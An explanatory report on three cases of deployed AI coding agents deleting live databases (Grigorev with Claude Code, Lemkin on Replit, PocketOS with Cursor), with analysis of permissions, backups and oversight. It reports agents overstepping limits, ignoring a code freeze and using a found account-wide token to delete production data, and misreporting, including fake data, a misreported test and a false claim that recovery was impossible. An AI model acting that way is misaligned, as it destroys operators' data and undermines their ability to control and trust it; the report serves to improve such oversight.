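# Deployed AI systems that caused irreversible harm: the documented cases and what they show about human oversight

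## What counts as irreversible harm from a deployed AI system

AI systems in ordinary use have deleted company databases, helped to put innocent people in jail, and killed or injured pedestrians. Some of this damage could be repaired, and some could not. One case from February 2026 falls close to the line between the two. Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online course provider DataTalks.Club, was moving a website to Amazon's cloud platform, Amazon Web Services (AWS), with the help of Claude Code, a programming assistant from Anthropic. The assistant ran a command that deleted his course platform's live database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, along with every backup he could see. Grigorev (2026) recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that AWS staff found a copy he could not see, and that he had his data back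 about 24 hours after the deletion.

### The system and the people around it

Claude Code was a deployed system here, meaning an AI system that acts on real people, property or data rather than only in a laboratory test. It was also an agent, because it carried out a task in several steps by running commands, whereas a plain chatbot only answers in text. Many deployed systems are not agents. A face recognition search, for example, returns a list of possible matches for police officers to act on. The European Union's AI Act covers both kinds, because its definition of an AI system, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, includes systems that produce predictions and recommendations as well as decisions.

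The developer is the organisation that builds the model or product, in this case Anthropic. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the system and decides what it may access. The supervisor is whoever should watch the system, approve its actions or take over from it. Grigorev was both operator and supervisor. This is common with coding agents but rare with self-driving cars, where a company operates the car and an employee watches the road. The AI Act's closest terms for developer and operator are "provider" and "deployer". The Act uses "operator" more broadly, for a category that includes both, according to a list from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator.

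A guard is anything that prevents, stops or reverses a damaging action. Access limits, approval steps and backups are all guards, but they work at different times.

### How a coding agent acts

The language model inside a coding agent produces only text, and a surrounding program turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to run something, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer, and a single request can lead to hundreds of commands.

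Those commands run with the user's access. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The agent can also act on remote machines if it can find an access token for them, a string that lets software act on an account. Each token has a scope, the set of actions it permits, and the agent can delete if that scope includes deletion.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that an agent's mistake is different in kind from a chatbot's, because a wrong command has already changed something, while a reader can discard a wrong answer. The paper adds that errors accumulate because each step builds on assumptions from earlier steps.

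Grigorev's deletion illustrates that accumulation. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what exists. The file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build it all again. He stopped it and told the agent to remove only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer to the new one. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then proposed running `terraform destroy`, saying this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one at a time. Grigorev found the proposal logical and let the agent run the command. He had not noticed that the agent had replaced the state file two steps earlier.

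Operators have several ways to limit what such a loop can damage. One long-standing practice is to separate production, the live system that customers use, from staging, a copy on which engineers try changes first. Grigorev had no such separation between his projects. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he had put the new website into the same Terraform setup as the course platform, against the advice in Claude's replies.

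A sandbox limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a default setup in which commands can read most of the computer but can write only inside the current project folder and contact only approved internet addresses. This protects a laptop better than it protects a remote database, because once the operator has approved the cloud provider's address, the agent can send deletion commands there.

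A permission prompt requires a person to approve the agent's next action before it runs. How well this works depends on that person's attention, and Anthropic warns that people who repeatedly click "approve" may review actions less closely. Recent versions of Claude Code start in a mode that mostly replaces these prompts with a separate classifier, which reviews most actions and blocks the ones it rates as risky.

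Some safeguards are only written instructions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces a standing instruction that tells the model to check with the user before it deletes files or drops database tables. This instruction is just part of the model's input and cannot by itself block a command. An instruction the user types during the session is even weaker. When a conversation outgrows the model's input limit, Claude Code condenses it, and Anthropic notes that detailed instructions from early on may get lost.

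Backups are a last resort. Claude Code copies each file before editing it so the user can undo the edit, but these copies do not cover remote systems such as databases.

### Degrees of reversibility

Irreversible harm is harm that the affected people cannot undo, such as death or time spent in jail. The law does not always require serious harm to be irreversible. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025) quotes the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which includes any death and any serious harm to health, property or the environment. The word "irreversible" appears only in the definition's clause on critical infrastructure.

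Lost data is harder to classify than a death because the loss is irreversible only if no copy exists. Suppose a small shop keeps its orders in one AWS database, and an AI agent deletes it with instructions to make no final copy and to erase the automatic backups. Under the rules in AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, the outcome depends on what the shop did beforehand.

| What the shop had arranged | Effect of the command | What the shop can do next |
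|---|---|---|
| Deletion protection switched on | AWS refuses it | Carry on as before |
| A manual snapshot, or backups replicated to another region | The database goes, the copy survives | Restore it, perhaps within the hour |
| No copy, but order emails and payment records elsewhere | Database and backups go | Rebuild by hand over weeks, with gaps |
| No copy and no other records | Database and backups go | Nothing: the data is lost for good |

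The command is the same in every row. "Within the hour" is realistic for a small database: Grigorev now tests his backup every night by restoring a fresh copy, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. But a restored copy is only as recent as the last backup, so a shop that backed up on Sunday and deleted its database on Wednesday would still have to reconstruct three days of orders. The last chance for the bottom two rows is AWS support, which AWS states might be able to recover a deleted database for up to six days. Grigorev seems to have benefited from similar help. Without it, his deletion would have fallen into two rows, because he was already planning how to reconstruct the course then in progress, but the records of older courses would have been permanently lost.

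Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, divide agent actions more finely, into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. "Compensable" means that a further action, such as a refund, can reach an acceptable equivalent at a known cost. Exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, the ability to write it back without another person's help, and that no outsider has already seen or acted on the change. Grigorev got his data back, but he had to wait for AWS staff, so under this scheme his deletion was hard to recover. A backup can't undo an agent's sending a private document to a stranger, because the stranger may already have read it.

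An undo command is therefore weak reassurance. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a small test file, a second writer changed it, and the researchers then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all eight trials, this returned the file to its original state but erased the second writer's work. Waghmare and Sufi also tried to label the reversibility of 536 agent tools in advance. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were more severe. Sufi mostly approved suggested ratings in batches, so the comparison doesn't measure accuracy, but it suggests that a tool's name isn't enough to tell whether its effects can be reversed.

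Whether an action is irreversible can also depend on who would pay to compensate for it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action irreversible if no compensation exists or if its cost is prohibitive, and a cost that is prohibitive for a two-person firm may be an ordinary expense for a bank.

Prior arrangements matter outside databases too. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 documented incidents and concluded that what people can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends on its deployment as well as the model. The conclusion rests on public reports, which seldom record approval settings in detail, so the evidence supports the general pattern better than any claim about which setting would have helped.

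### Bugs and misjudged capabilities

A system has a bug when it doesn't do what its makers designed it to do. If it works as built but someone trusted it to do more than it could, the error is a misjudged capability.

In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a short circuit in the braking computer. A separate standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that come from an inadequate specification or inadequate performance, such as a camera system that has no fault but cannot pick out a pedestrian at night.

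Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, sorted 283 reported failures of deployed systems and separated engineering failures from communication failures, in which someone overstated or misrepresented what a product could do. They observe that communication failures often accompany the other kinds. Among their cases is a formula that the US state of Idaho built in 2011 to set limits on public assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. The underlying data was so poor that the builders had to throw out two thirds of the records, which is an engineering failure. The officials who reviewed appeals should have caught the formula's errors, but they deferred to it because they regarded its results as beyond their authority and expertise to question.

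Grigorev's case has the same mixture, though the bug is harder to pin down. Terraform worked as designed and deleted what the state file listed. The agent was wrong about what that file contained, but no specification defines a language model's correct output for every request, so whether to call the error a bug is partly a matter of taste. Grigorev mainly blames misplaced trust. He writes that reviewing Terraform's plans was the last safety layer, and he had delegated it to the agent. He now reviews every plan and runs every command himself.

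Developers can also misjudge their own systems. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) attributes many failures to mismeasuring or misunderstanding what a model can do, and adds that some shortcomings appear only after deployment. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives recent examples of agents that had been judged capable in internal assessments, including one from the software company Replit that deleted a production database.

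### Which cases count, and how far to trust the accounts

The cases that follow are accidents in real use. They exclude attacks and deliberate misuse, because these mainly show what a hostile person can make a system do, and laboratory tests, because nobody suffers the consequences. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) draws similar lines, separating realised harm from demonstrated capability, and failures without an adversary from attacks. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. The registry lists this as a demonstration because there is no documented harm to any customer. Careless use is included here. ISO likewise excludes deliberate abuse from its standard but keeps misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, and it is very foreseeable that an operator will trust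 an agent too far.

The quality of the evidence for these accidents varies. Official investigators can usually demand records and question witnesses, and they have no product to defend. But their investigations are slow and mostly follow deaths and serious injuries; no agency routinely investigates a deleted database. A company examining its own failure has the logs and the engineers who understand them, but it has an interest in the result and chooses what to publish. A victim's post is often the earliest account and sometimes the only one. Victims know what happened on the screen but can rarely see the developer's records. Grigorev's post is somewhat more credible because he blames himself, but it is the only source for what AWS found.

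Retellings also introduce errors. Fortune (2026) traced Grigorev's deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which agrees with his account. But the OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), includes an AI-generated summary in which he "lost 2.5 years of data". A count of permanent losses based on such summaries would include this one, even though AWS restored the data within a day.

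Victims also tend to quote the agent's explanation of what went wrong. The same model writes that explanation after the event and may be mistaken about the cause. The session log is better evidence. Claude Code, for example, saves every message, command and result in a file on the user's computer.

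## The Replit agent that deleted a live database during a code freeze

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building in public. He had told it to change nothing. The agent then wrote that nobody could restore the data. This was false, and Lemkin had the data back by 19 July. Most of the evidence comes from his posts on X, the screenshots he chose to publish and short statements by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad.

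### Nine days with the agent

Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people starting software subscription businesses. He was trying "vibe coding", which means describing an app in ordinary language and letting an AI system write it. Replit sells this service to people who cannot program and hosts the finished apps. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) follows his posts from 12 July, when he was pleased with a prototype that had taken him a few hours. His latest project was an app built around a database of business contacts. On 17 July, three and a half days into it, he reported $607.70 in charges beyond his $25-a-month plan, but said he wasn't even angry. According to The Stack, Replit's agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

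Before the deletion, Lemkin complained that the agent had spent a whole day covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had misreported a unit test, an automatic check on one small piece of a program. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates this to 17 July. He later said that the agent had also filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. In a post of 18 July, which Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces, he wrote that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes", periods in which nobody may change a program, usually because a release is near or something has gone wrong.

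According to Lemkin's posts, the deletion happened late on 17 July or overnight. He had declared a freeze on code and actions, and when he returned to the project the records were gone. According to its messages, the agent ran commands without permission after database queries returned empty results. SaaStr reported the loss of 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, but Tom's Hardware says these figures came from the agent's own messages.

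In some retellings, including the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), the agent invented records to hide the deletion. Lemkin's posts support a looser connection between the fake data and the deletion. Before he reported the deletion, he complained that the agent was using fake data to cover up bugs, and the false statement he documented afterwards was about data recovery. SaaStr's account links his eleven warnings in capital letters to the freeze, while The Register quotes a video in which he seems to link them to the fictional people.

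### Why the freeze did not stop the agent

The freeze was a sentence in a conversation, so the model received it as one more part of its input. Such an instruction makes a forbidden command less likely, but other parts of the input, such as the output of earlier commands, can make it more likely. For example, an empty query result looks like a fault, and a coding model's training favours repairing faults.

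A limit that software enforces takes effect after the model has made its choice. The table compares the two for a single delete command.

| Step | Freeze written in the chat | Freeze enforced through read-only access |
|---|---|---|
| The user forbids changes | The sentence joins the model's input | The platform also removes the agent's permission to write |
| The model generates a command | Probably a harmless one, but possibly a deletion | The same |
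| The agent's program sends a deletion to the database | The command arrives | The command arrives |
| The database checks permissions | It finds nothing wrong and deletes the records | It refuses and returns an error |

Replit does not appear to have published a log of the session, so the left-hand sequence is a reconstruction from SaaStr's account and the usual design of coding agents. But SaaStr and Masad agree on the important point, that an agent working on development could delete production data.

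Small failure rates also add up over a long project. If a model breaks a freeze in one of every thousand steps at which it could, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation over a thousand such steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Repeating the instruction in capital letters may lower the rate per step, but it doesn't change the agent's permissions. A correctly configured read-only account gives the same protection at every step.

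Lemkin could not easily have set up such an account. Until that summer, Replit apps "used a single database for both development and live customer data", according to a company announcement excerpted by PulseAugur. The agent needed to write to a database to build the app, and the only one was live. Replit also had no mode for discussing the project without risking an edit. On 20 July Lemkin wrote that nobody could enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit. He reported that the agent had broken his latest freeze within seconds of that post.

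### What happened to the data

When Lemkin looked into recovery, the agent's replies stated that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that all versions of his were gone. He posted on 19 July that the rollback had worked after all. SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed it had restored the database from a backup and called the agent's statement a "hallucination". Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but Fast Company, as quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit with the recovery.

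Lemkin and Replit agree that the data was restored, but differ over who restored it. The OECD entry's description of "permanent data loss" is therefore wrong. Kumar and colleagues list the case in their registry as "real data loss", which is fair if it means temporary loss. It is less certain that every record was restored, since a rollback discards any changes made after the chosen checkpoint, and neither side seems to have published a count.

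Replit already had the means to recover the data. In May, two months earlier, it had released previews of saved checkpoints and a "time travel" feature (Replit, 2025). Neon, which hosted Replit's databases, describes each checkpoint as a saved version of both code and data. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback reverses database changes. But Masad said the agent lacked access to the proper internal documentation. Lemkin was in effect asking a model without that documentation about Replit's backups, and its answer would have been plausible for many other databases.

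That answer could have done more lasting damage than the deletion. Neon typically kept a database's history for up to seven days, so a user who believed the agent and spent a week rebuilding by hand might have let the only copy expire. Lemkin lost a day or two at most. He told Fortune that if he had known then what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's account and found that it was wrong. The provider's documentation and support staff are better sources than the agent because they do not depend on the system that has just failed. There must also be a copy that the agent's commands cannot reach. In the later PocketOS deletion, the backups were within reach and were deleted too.

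### What the agent's explanation is worth

Several news outlets treated Lemkin's screenshots as a confession. In them, the agent described "a catastrophic error of judgement" and wrote that it had "panicked". When Lemkin asked for a severity score, it answered 95 out of 100.

The model produced these messages by the same process as the delete command. It received the conversation so far, including a question from Lemkin that already mentioned the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze, and generated a fitting reply. It had the text of the earlier command but no record of the computation that produced it. People who apologise for such mistakes often write that they panicked, and a model trained on human writing can reproduce the phrase whether or not anything like panic took place. Torsten Volk, an analyst, similarly told TechTarget that a model predicts what "sounds right".

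Some of the agent's statements can be checked, and those proved unreliable. Its claim that the database versions had been destroyed was false. It also described the loss of "months of work", although Lemkin had been working with it for nine days (the contacts themselves may have taken longer to collect). Its statements about motive are harder to check, so they deserve even less weight. Lemkin's charge that the agent lied is also hard to check, because lying requires knowing the truth, and the missing documentation is a simpler explanation for the claim about rollback.

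An agent's account is still useful as a lead, because an engineer can search the log for any command it mentions. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, argue that the account alone is not enough evidence to settle an insurance claim, and they are wary of logs that an agent can edit. They cite METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which investigated a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI agents and found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. Hua and colleagues propose that the software around the model sign a running fingerprint of the log after every action and send it to the user, who could then detect later changes.

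### What Replit changed

Masad responded in a post on 20 July, which NDTV reproduces. He wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit does not appear to have published the postmortem. Hua and colleagues point out that the refund depended on the chief executive's goodwill. A contract might not have offered much more: they note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions.

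Replit quickly introduced the most important remedy, separate development and production databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported it in beta on 24 July. Replit states in its current documentation that the agent "is not able to modify the production database" and can only read a copy of it. Lemkin's freeze had no such enforced limit. However, when a user publishes an app, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database, such as removing a column, carry over to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval, so the protection still depends partly on how carefully the user reads a warning.

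Under Replit's previous system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so the original and the copy used the same data. Replit did not shut down these shared databases until 8 June 2026. Its promise about production applies to databases that Replit manages, so a user who gives the agent the password to an outside live database may be recreating Lemkin's situation.

Replit shipped the planning mode on 5 September (Replit, 2025). It is unclear how the mode works now, because two of the company's help pages, both online in November 2026, conflict. *Plan mode* describes a switch that lets users ask questions without any change to code or data. The other page, on when to plan and when to build, describes planning "without a separate mode" and advises users to state explicitly that they want no implementation. If the second page describes the current product, the protection again depends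 on the agent following an instruction in the chat.

Replit has improved database recovery, though with time limits. According to its *Data recovery* page, users can roll a development database back to a checkpoint and restore a production database to a chosen moment, with seven days of history on the Core plan. In September 2026 Replit added daily production backups, which users have to turn on (Replit, 2026). If a user removes a whole production database, Replit cuts off access at once but waits seven days before erasing the data, which is called a soft delete.

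Meanwhile, Replit has been giving its agent more work on live apps. Releasebot's *Replit Release Notes* (2026) lists a Monitoring Agent, added in October, that investigates faults in published apps and tries to repair them. By default a person reviews and publishes the repair, but an experimental setting lets the agent publish it once its own checks have passed.

### An unfit tool or a careless user

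One can blame the product for the deletion. Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoted the story of an operations manager with no coding skills whose Replit software saved his company $145,000. Customers like him cannot be expected to ask whether their test and live data share a database. SaaStr asked in its account whether the shared database was "Our fault?" and said the issue had never occurred to the team. Masad himself said that such a deletion should never be possible, which concedes most of the case against the product.

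The Stack was much less sympathetic to Lemkin. It observed that he had never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, that "production" was a grand word for a hastily built pet project, and that the manual would have told him about the rollback. The missing prompts matter because they would show how clearly he had worded the freeze. The manual matters less than The Stack suggests, because reading it would have helped him restore the data sooner but would not have stopped the agent. If the app was only a pet project, trying a new tool on it was fairly reasonable.

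A stronger criticism of Lemkin is that he had ample warning. By his own account, the agent had already ignored freezes and invented data, yet he kept using it while the contacts were in the only database it could write to. The roughly 2,400 records would have fit in an ordinary spreadsheet, and a copy stored elsewhere would have made the agent's false statement about recovery almost harmless.

On the published evidence, Replit's design explains the deletion better than Lemkin's carelessness does, because the platform let the agent write to live data and had no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin was partly responsible because he relied on the platform for his only ready copy of the data. He seems to have learned that lesson. In SaaStr's *We’ve Now Shipped 3 Vibe Coded Apps to Production*, he describes releasing three more vibe-coded apps, all designed to keep the company's ten years of articles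 out of the agent's reach.

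## The Cursor agent that deleted PocketOS's database and its backups

Unlike Lemkin on Replit, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses, had a staging environment separate from production. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent working in staging still deleted the production database and every backup the company could see. The agent was part of Cursor, Anysphere's code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS got its data back two days later because its hosting company, Railway, held other copies.

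Nearly all the evidence comes from two interested parties, neither of which published a full log. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab gave Railway's version on the company blog the following Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Later accounts disagree on the date. Crane calls 23 April "the day before our incident", which puts the deletion on 24 April, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) correctly gives that date. But Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), puts the deletion on Saturday, the day of Crane's post, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* files it under 27 April.

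### A single request

The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch, meaning that one program rejected another's password or key. According to Crane, it tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, the disk storage where a hosted database keeps its files. Some databases set their password only when they first start on an empty disk, so engineers sometimes fix a mismatch in a disposable test database by wiping its storage and starting again. Crane does not say whether the agent's mismatch was of this kind.

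The agent needed an access token to delete a volume, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which other software gives the host instructions. The request contained the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. It did not name an environment, so nothing in it distinguished staging from production. Railway's system accepted the token and ran the command. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

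Abdelwahab confirms the request and the token, so those facts are fairly secure, but the agent's reason for sending the request is less certain. As Futurism pointed out, Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis, which has the same weakness as the Replit agent's explanation. When Crane asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the environments shared the volume. Neither Crane nor Railway has explained how the agent came to use a production volume's number during a staging task. The two environments may have shared one volume, or the agent may have used the wrong number from a list.

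Crane treats the agent's message as a confession that it broke explicit safety rules. One rule it quoted was never to guess. The other was not to run destructive "git commands", which act on a project's version history, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, and the quoted rule doesn't mention databases or hosting. A sensible engineer would extend it to more destructive actions, but as worded it was a weaker prohibition than Crane suggests.

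### The token

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service, but it had account-wide scope. Railway's *Public API* page describes this as the broadest kind of token, allowing any action the user can take on any of their resources, and warns users not to share it. Crane writes that he didn't know the token had this scope, that the page where he created it gave no warning, and that he would never have stored it if he had known.

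He also claims that nobody can limit a Railway token by environment or resource, and that every token is "effectively root", or all-powerful. He seems to be wrong about this, since Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment. But Crane has a point about operations because, going by that list, ordinary tokens restrict where a user can act but not which actions they can take. Only a separate system, for outside apps that act on a user's behalf, offers finer permissions.

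This weakens Abdelwahab's statement that "the right scope existed". Custom domains usually belong to the production environment, so a token limited to production would have let Crane manage his domains. But as far as Railway's list shows, that token could also have deleted the production volume.

Abdelwahab admits that Railway's design contributed. He writes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious, and that "the path of least resistance produced a token with more access" than the work needed. The company already had some idea of the problem. In January, Railway (2026) promoted a new login feature by describing how users of connected platforms had to create a token with the right scope and "hope they didn't mess up the permissions".

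### An interface without an undo

A person who deleted the same volume by hand would have had two days to undo the deletion. Railway (2025) had introduced a 48-hour soft delete for volumes in August 2025, acknowledging that mistaken deletions had been final until then. On 3 April 2026, three weeks before the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) extended the same grace period to whole projects that users delete from the command line. But the API's `volumeDelete` command still erased volumes immediately. Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment scripts had come to rely on the API carrying out requests without delay.

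Another customer had already lost data because of this gap. In *Postgres volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) described trying on 13 April to remove one of two volumes attached at the same place. The customer used the API and chose the volume with the production data. The thread does not mention an AI agent. The customer asked whether Railway had any snapshot or backup of its own. An employee replied that the API deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

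Eleven days later Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who answered, "Oh my. That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." By "evals" he presumably meant automated tests of how agents behave on the platform. His support staff had just told a customer that the behaviour he thought impossible was documented.

The 13 April mistake also weakens part of Railway's explanation. Abdelwahab says that people, unlike agents, know that production and staging mean different things. But a person apparently made much the same mistake as the agent, through the same command, though his claim may still be true on average.

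### Backups inside the volume

Railway's ordinary backups depended on the volume they were meant to protect. Customers could schedule them daily, weekly or monthly, but Railway's *Backups* page states, "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." The agent's request to delete the volume therefore also removed the backups from Crane's view. Such backups are useful mainly when the volume still exists, for example after a faulty program corrupts some records.

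A customer had raised this risk in an earlier forum thread, *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. The user, tlonny, described often wiping test volumes and worried about one day wiping production by accident and losing the backups too.

Agents can also destroy a nearby backup directly, without a cascading deletion. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small AI models ordinary database chores on nine database systems, with a copy of the orders table stored next to the original. With default settings, 392 trials ended in permanent loss of protected records, and in 215 of these only the backup copy was lost. In most of those 215, the agent was told to remove everything not on a list, and the backup was not on it. In the rest, the agent had to free disk space and dropped the copy to do so.

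### Which change would have saved the data

The table changes one link at a time and keeps the others the same. The outcomes are inferences from the two accounts and Railway's documentation, and do not account for Railway's later recovery of the data.

| Single change | What happens on 24 April | Data lost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent checks what uses the volume, and stops | It sends no deletion request | None |
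| The token covers staging only | Railway refuses to delete a production volume | None |
| The token covers production only | The deletion probably succeeds | Three months |
| The token permits only domain changes | Railway refuses | None |
| The API waits 48 hours before erasing | PocketOS goes offline until Crane restores the volume | None |
| Backups survive the volume's deletion | Crane restores the newest one | Up to a day with daily backups, up to a month with monthly ones |

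Any one of several changes would have been enough, but an operator could rely on some more than others. The first depends on the model making a check at one step, which it had not done despite the safety rules already in its input. The token changes depend on Crane choosing well, and Railway does not seem to have offered an ordinary token limited to domain changes. A delayed deletion would work even if the agent and the customer were careless, as long as somebody noticed in time. Crane wrote publicly to Cooper within ten minutes, so he would have had nearly the full two days to stop the deletion.

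Kaya and colleagues provide some experimental support for putting recovery ahead of permissions. In a part of their study without any AI, they ran scripted versions of typical mistakes on four databases. With no preparation, 17 of the 21 mistakes tried on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, permanently destroyed protected records. With the minimum backup that the vendor's documentation describes, none did, and the other three databases gave the same result. The test made backups look more effective than they would usually be, because the researchers took them just before the mistakes, when there was no newer data to lose.

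Restricting the account's permissions prevented every outright deletion of a table but only a quarter of the mass deletions of records. It prevented none of the deletions that used a found credential, because limits on an agent's own account do not apply when it uses another account's password. The PocketOS agent also used a credential it had found. In the trials with live models, the researchers left an administrator's password in a table. Qwen3.5-9B used the password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it, and Gemma-4-12B did so in 4 of 34. Both models are far smaller than Claude Opus 4.6, so these rates are a poor guide to how often Cursor's agent would do the same, but they show that the behaviour is not limited to one product.

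### The recovery

When Crane published his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. By then he had restored a three-month-old backup, and his customers were working again with large gaps in their records. He does not say where that backup was stored, but it must have been outside the deleted volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and the OECD entry both report a 30-hour outage, but Crane's figure is the time since the deletion.

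On Sunday Cooper intervened, and both men told ABC News that Railway then restored the data within 30 minutes. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, even those who haven't set up backups, in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost. He also writes that the cascade had made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, whereas Crane said the agent deleted them. Cooper mentions both kinds of backup in his statement but doesn't specify which he used. Kaya and colleagues attribute the recovery to Railway's own backups, and Abdelwahab's emphasis on the offsite copies suggests the same.

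If the restoration took half an hour, most of the two-day wait probably had no technical cause. Railway had the data, but nobody told Crane for a day and a half. The 13 April customer had asked for the same kind of copy. If Railway keeps disaster backups for everyone, one may have existed when its employee called that customer's deletion permanent. The thread shows no attempt to find one, and the forum's software later marked the case as solved because nobody had replied.

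### What PocketOS lost

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full", while PC Gamer reports that Railway recovered a more recent backup than the one Crane had. Neither Railway nor PocketOS has published when that backup was made. If it was made a few hours before the deletion, PocketOS may have lost the data added in between.

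The disruption was irreversible. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Three months of reservations and new sign-ups were missing. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe went on billing his newest customers, who were missing from the restored database. He expected the reconciliation to take weeks. Railway's recovery presumably shortened that work, though somebody still had to combine the recovered records with whatever customers had entered over the weekend.

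Neither Crane nor the press gave a figure for lost trade, and it is not known whether any rental business left PocketOS. Crane's trust in his suppliers seems to have returned quickly. On Saturday he was advising others to reconsider Railway and had contacted lawyers. After the data was recovered, he wrote that he had always loved Railway's service, and he told ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish on AI". The OECD's AI-generated summary reports "significant data loss" and omits the recovery. Its entries on Grigorev and Replit contain the same kind of error.

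### Railway's changes

Railway changed the API within four days. Its product notice of 1 May announced that volume deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, as they do in the dashboard, so that "an overeager agent can't wipe out data in a single round-trip" (Railway, 2026). sungkhum received the same confirmation in the support thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well. Railway's *Changelog* for 15 May also lists point-in-time recovery for PostgreSQL databases, which lets users restore a database to a chosen moment.

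Abdelwahab writes that the problem "can't happen moving forward". This is true of the exact request the agent sent, but someone still has to notice the deletion within 48 hours, so a volume deleted on Friday evening is gone by Sunday evening. The grace period also covers deleting a volume but not wiping its contents. *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) reports that a customer accidentally replaced a production volume on 7 May, and a reply in the thread drew that distinction. Railway's documentation still warned in December 2026 that a wipe deletes all backups. To protect against losing the volume itself, Railway recommends "logical dumps", separate files from which the customer can rebuild the database.

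Abdelwahab promised only to take another look at the design of token scopes. He also directs customers to a Railway service that gives agents short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and writes that with these it is "not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because the PocketOS agent got around Railway's existing protections with a token it found on the user's machine, and an agent on the new service could do the same if it found another.

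### Agent, customer and host

Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old part of the API. That wording puts most of the blame on the customer, and Computing reported that many users on X took a similar view. PocketOS did make mistakes. It left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and it kept its only recent backups on Railway, although Railway documented that deleting a volume also deletes its backups. With a nightly backup at another provider, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings instead of three months.

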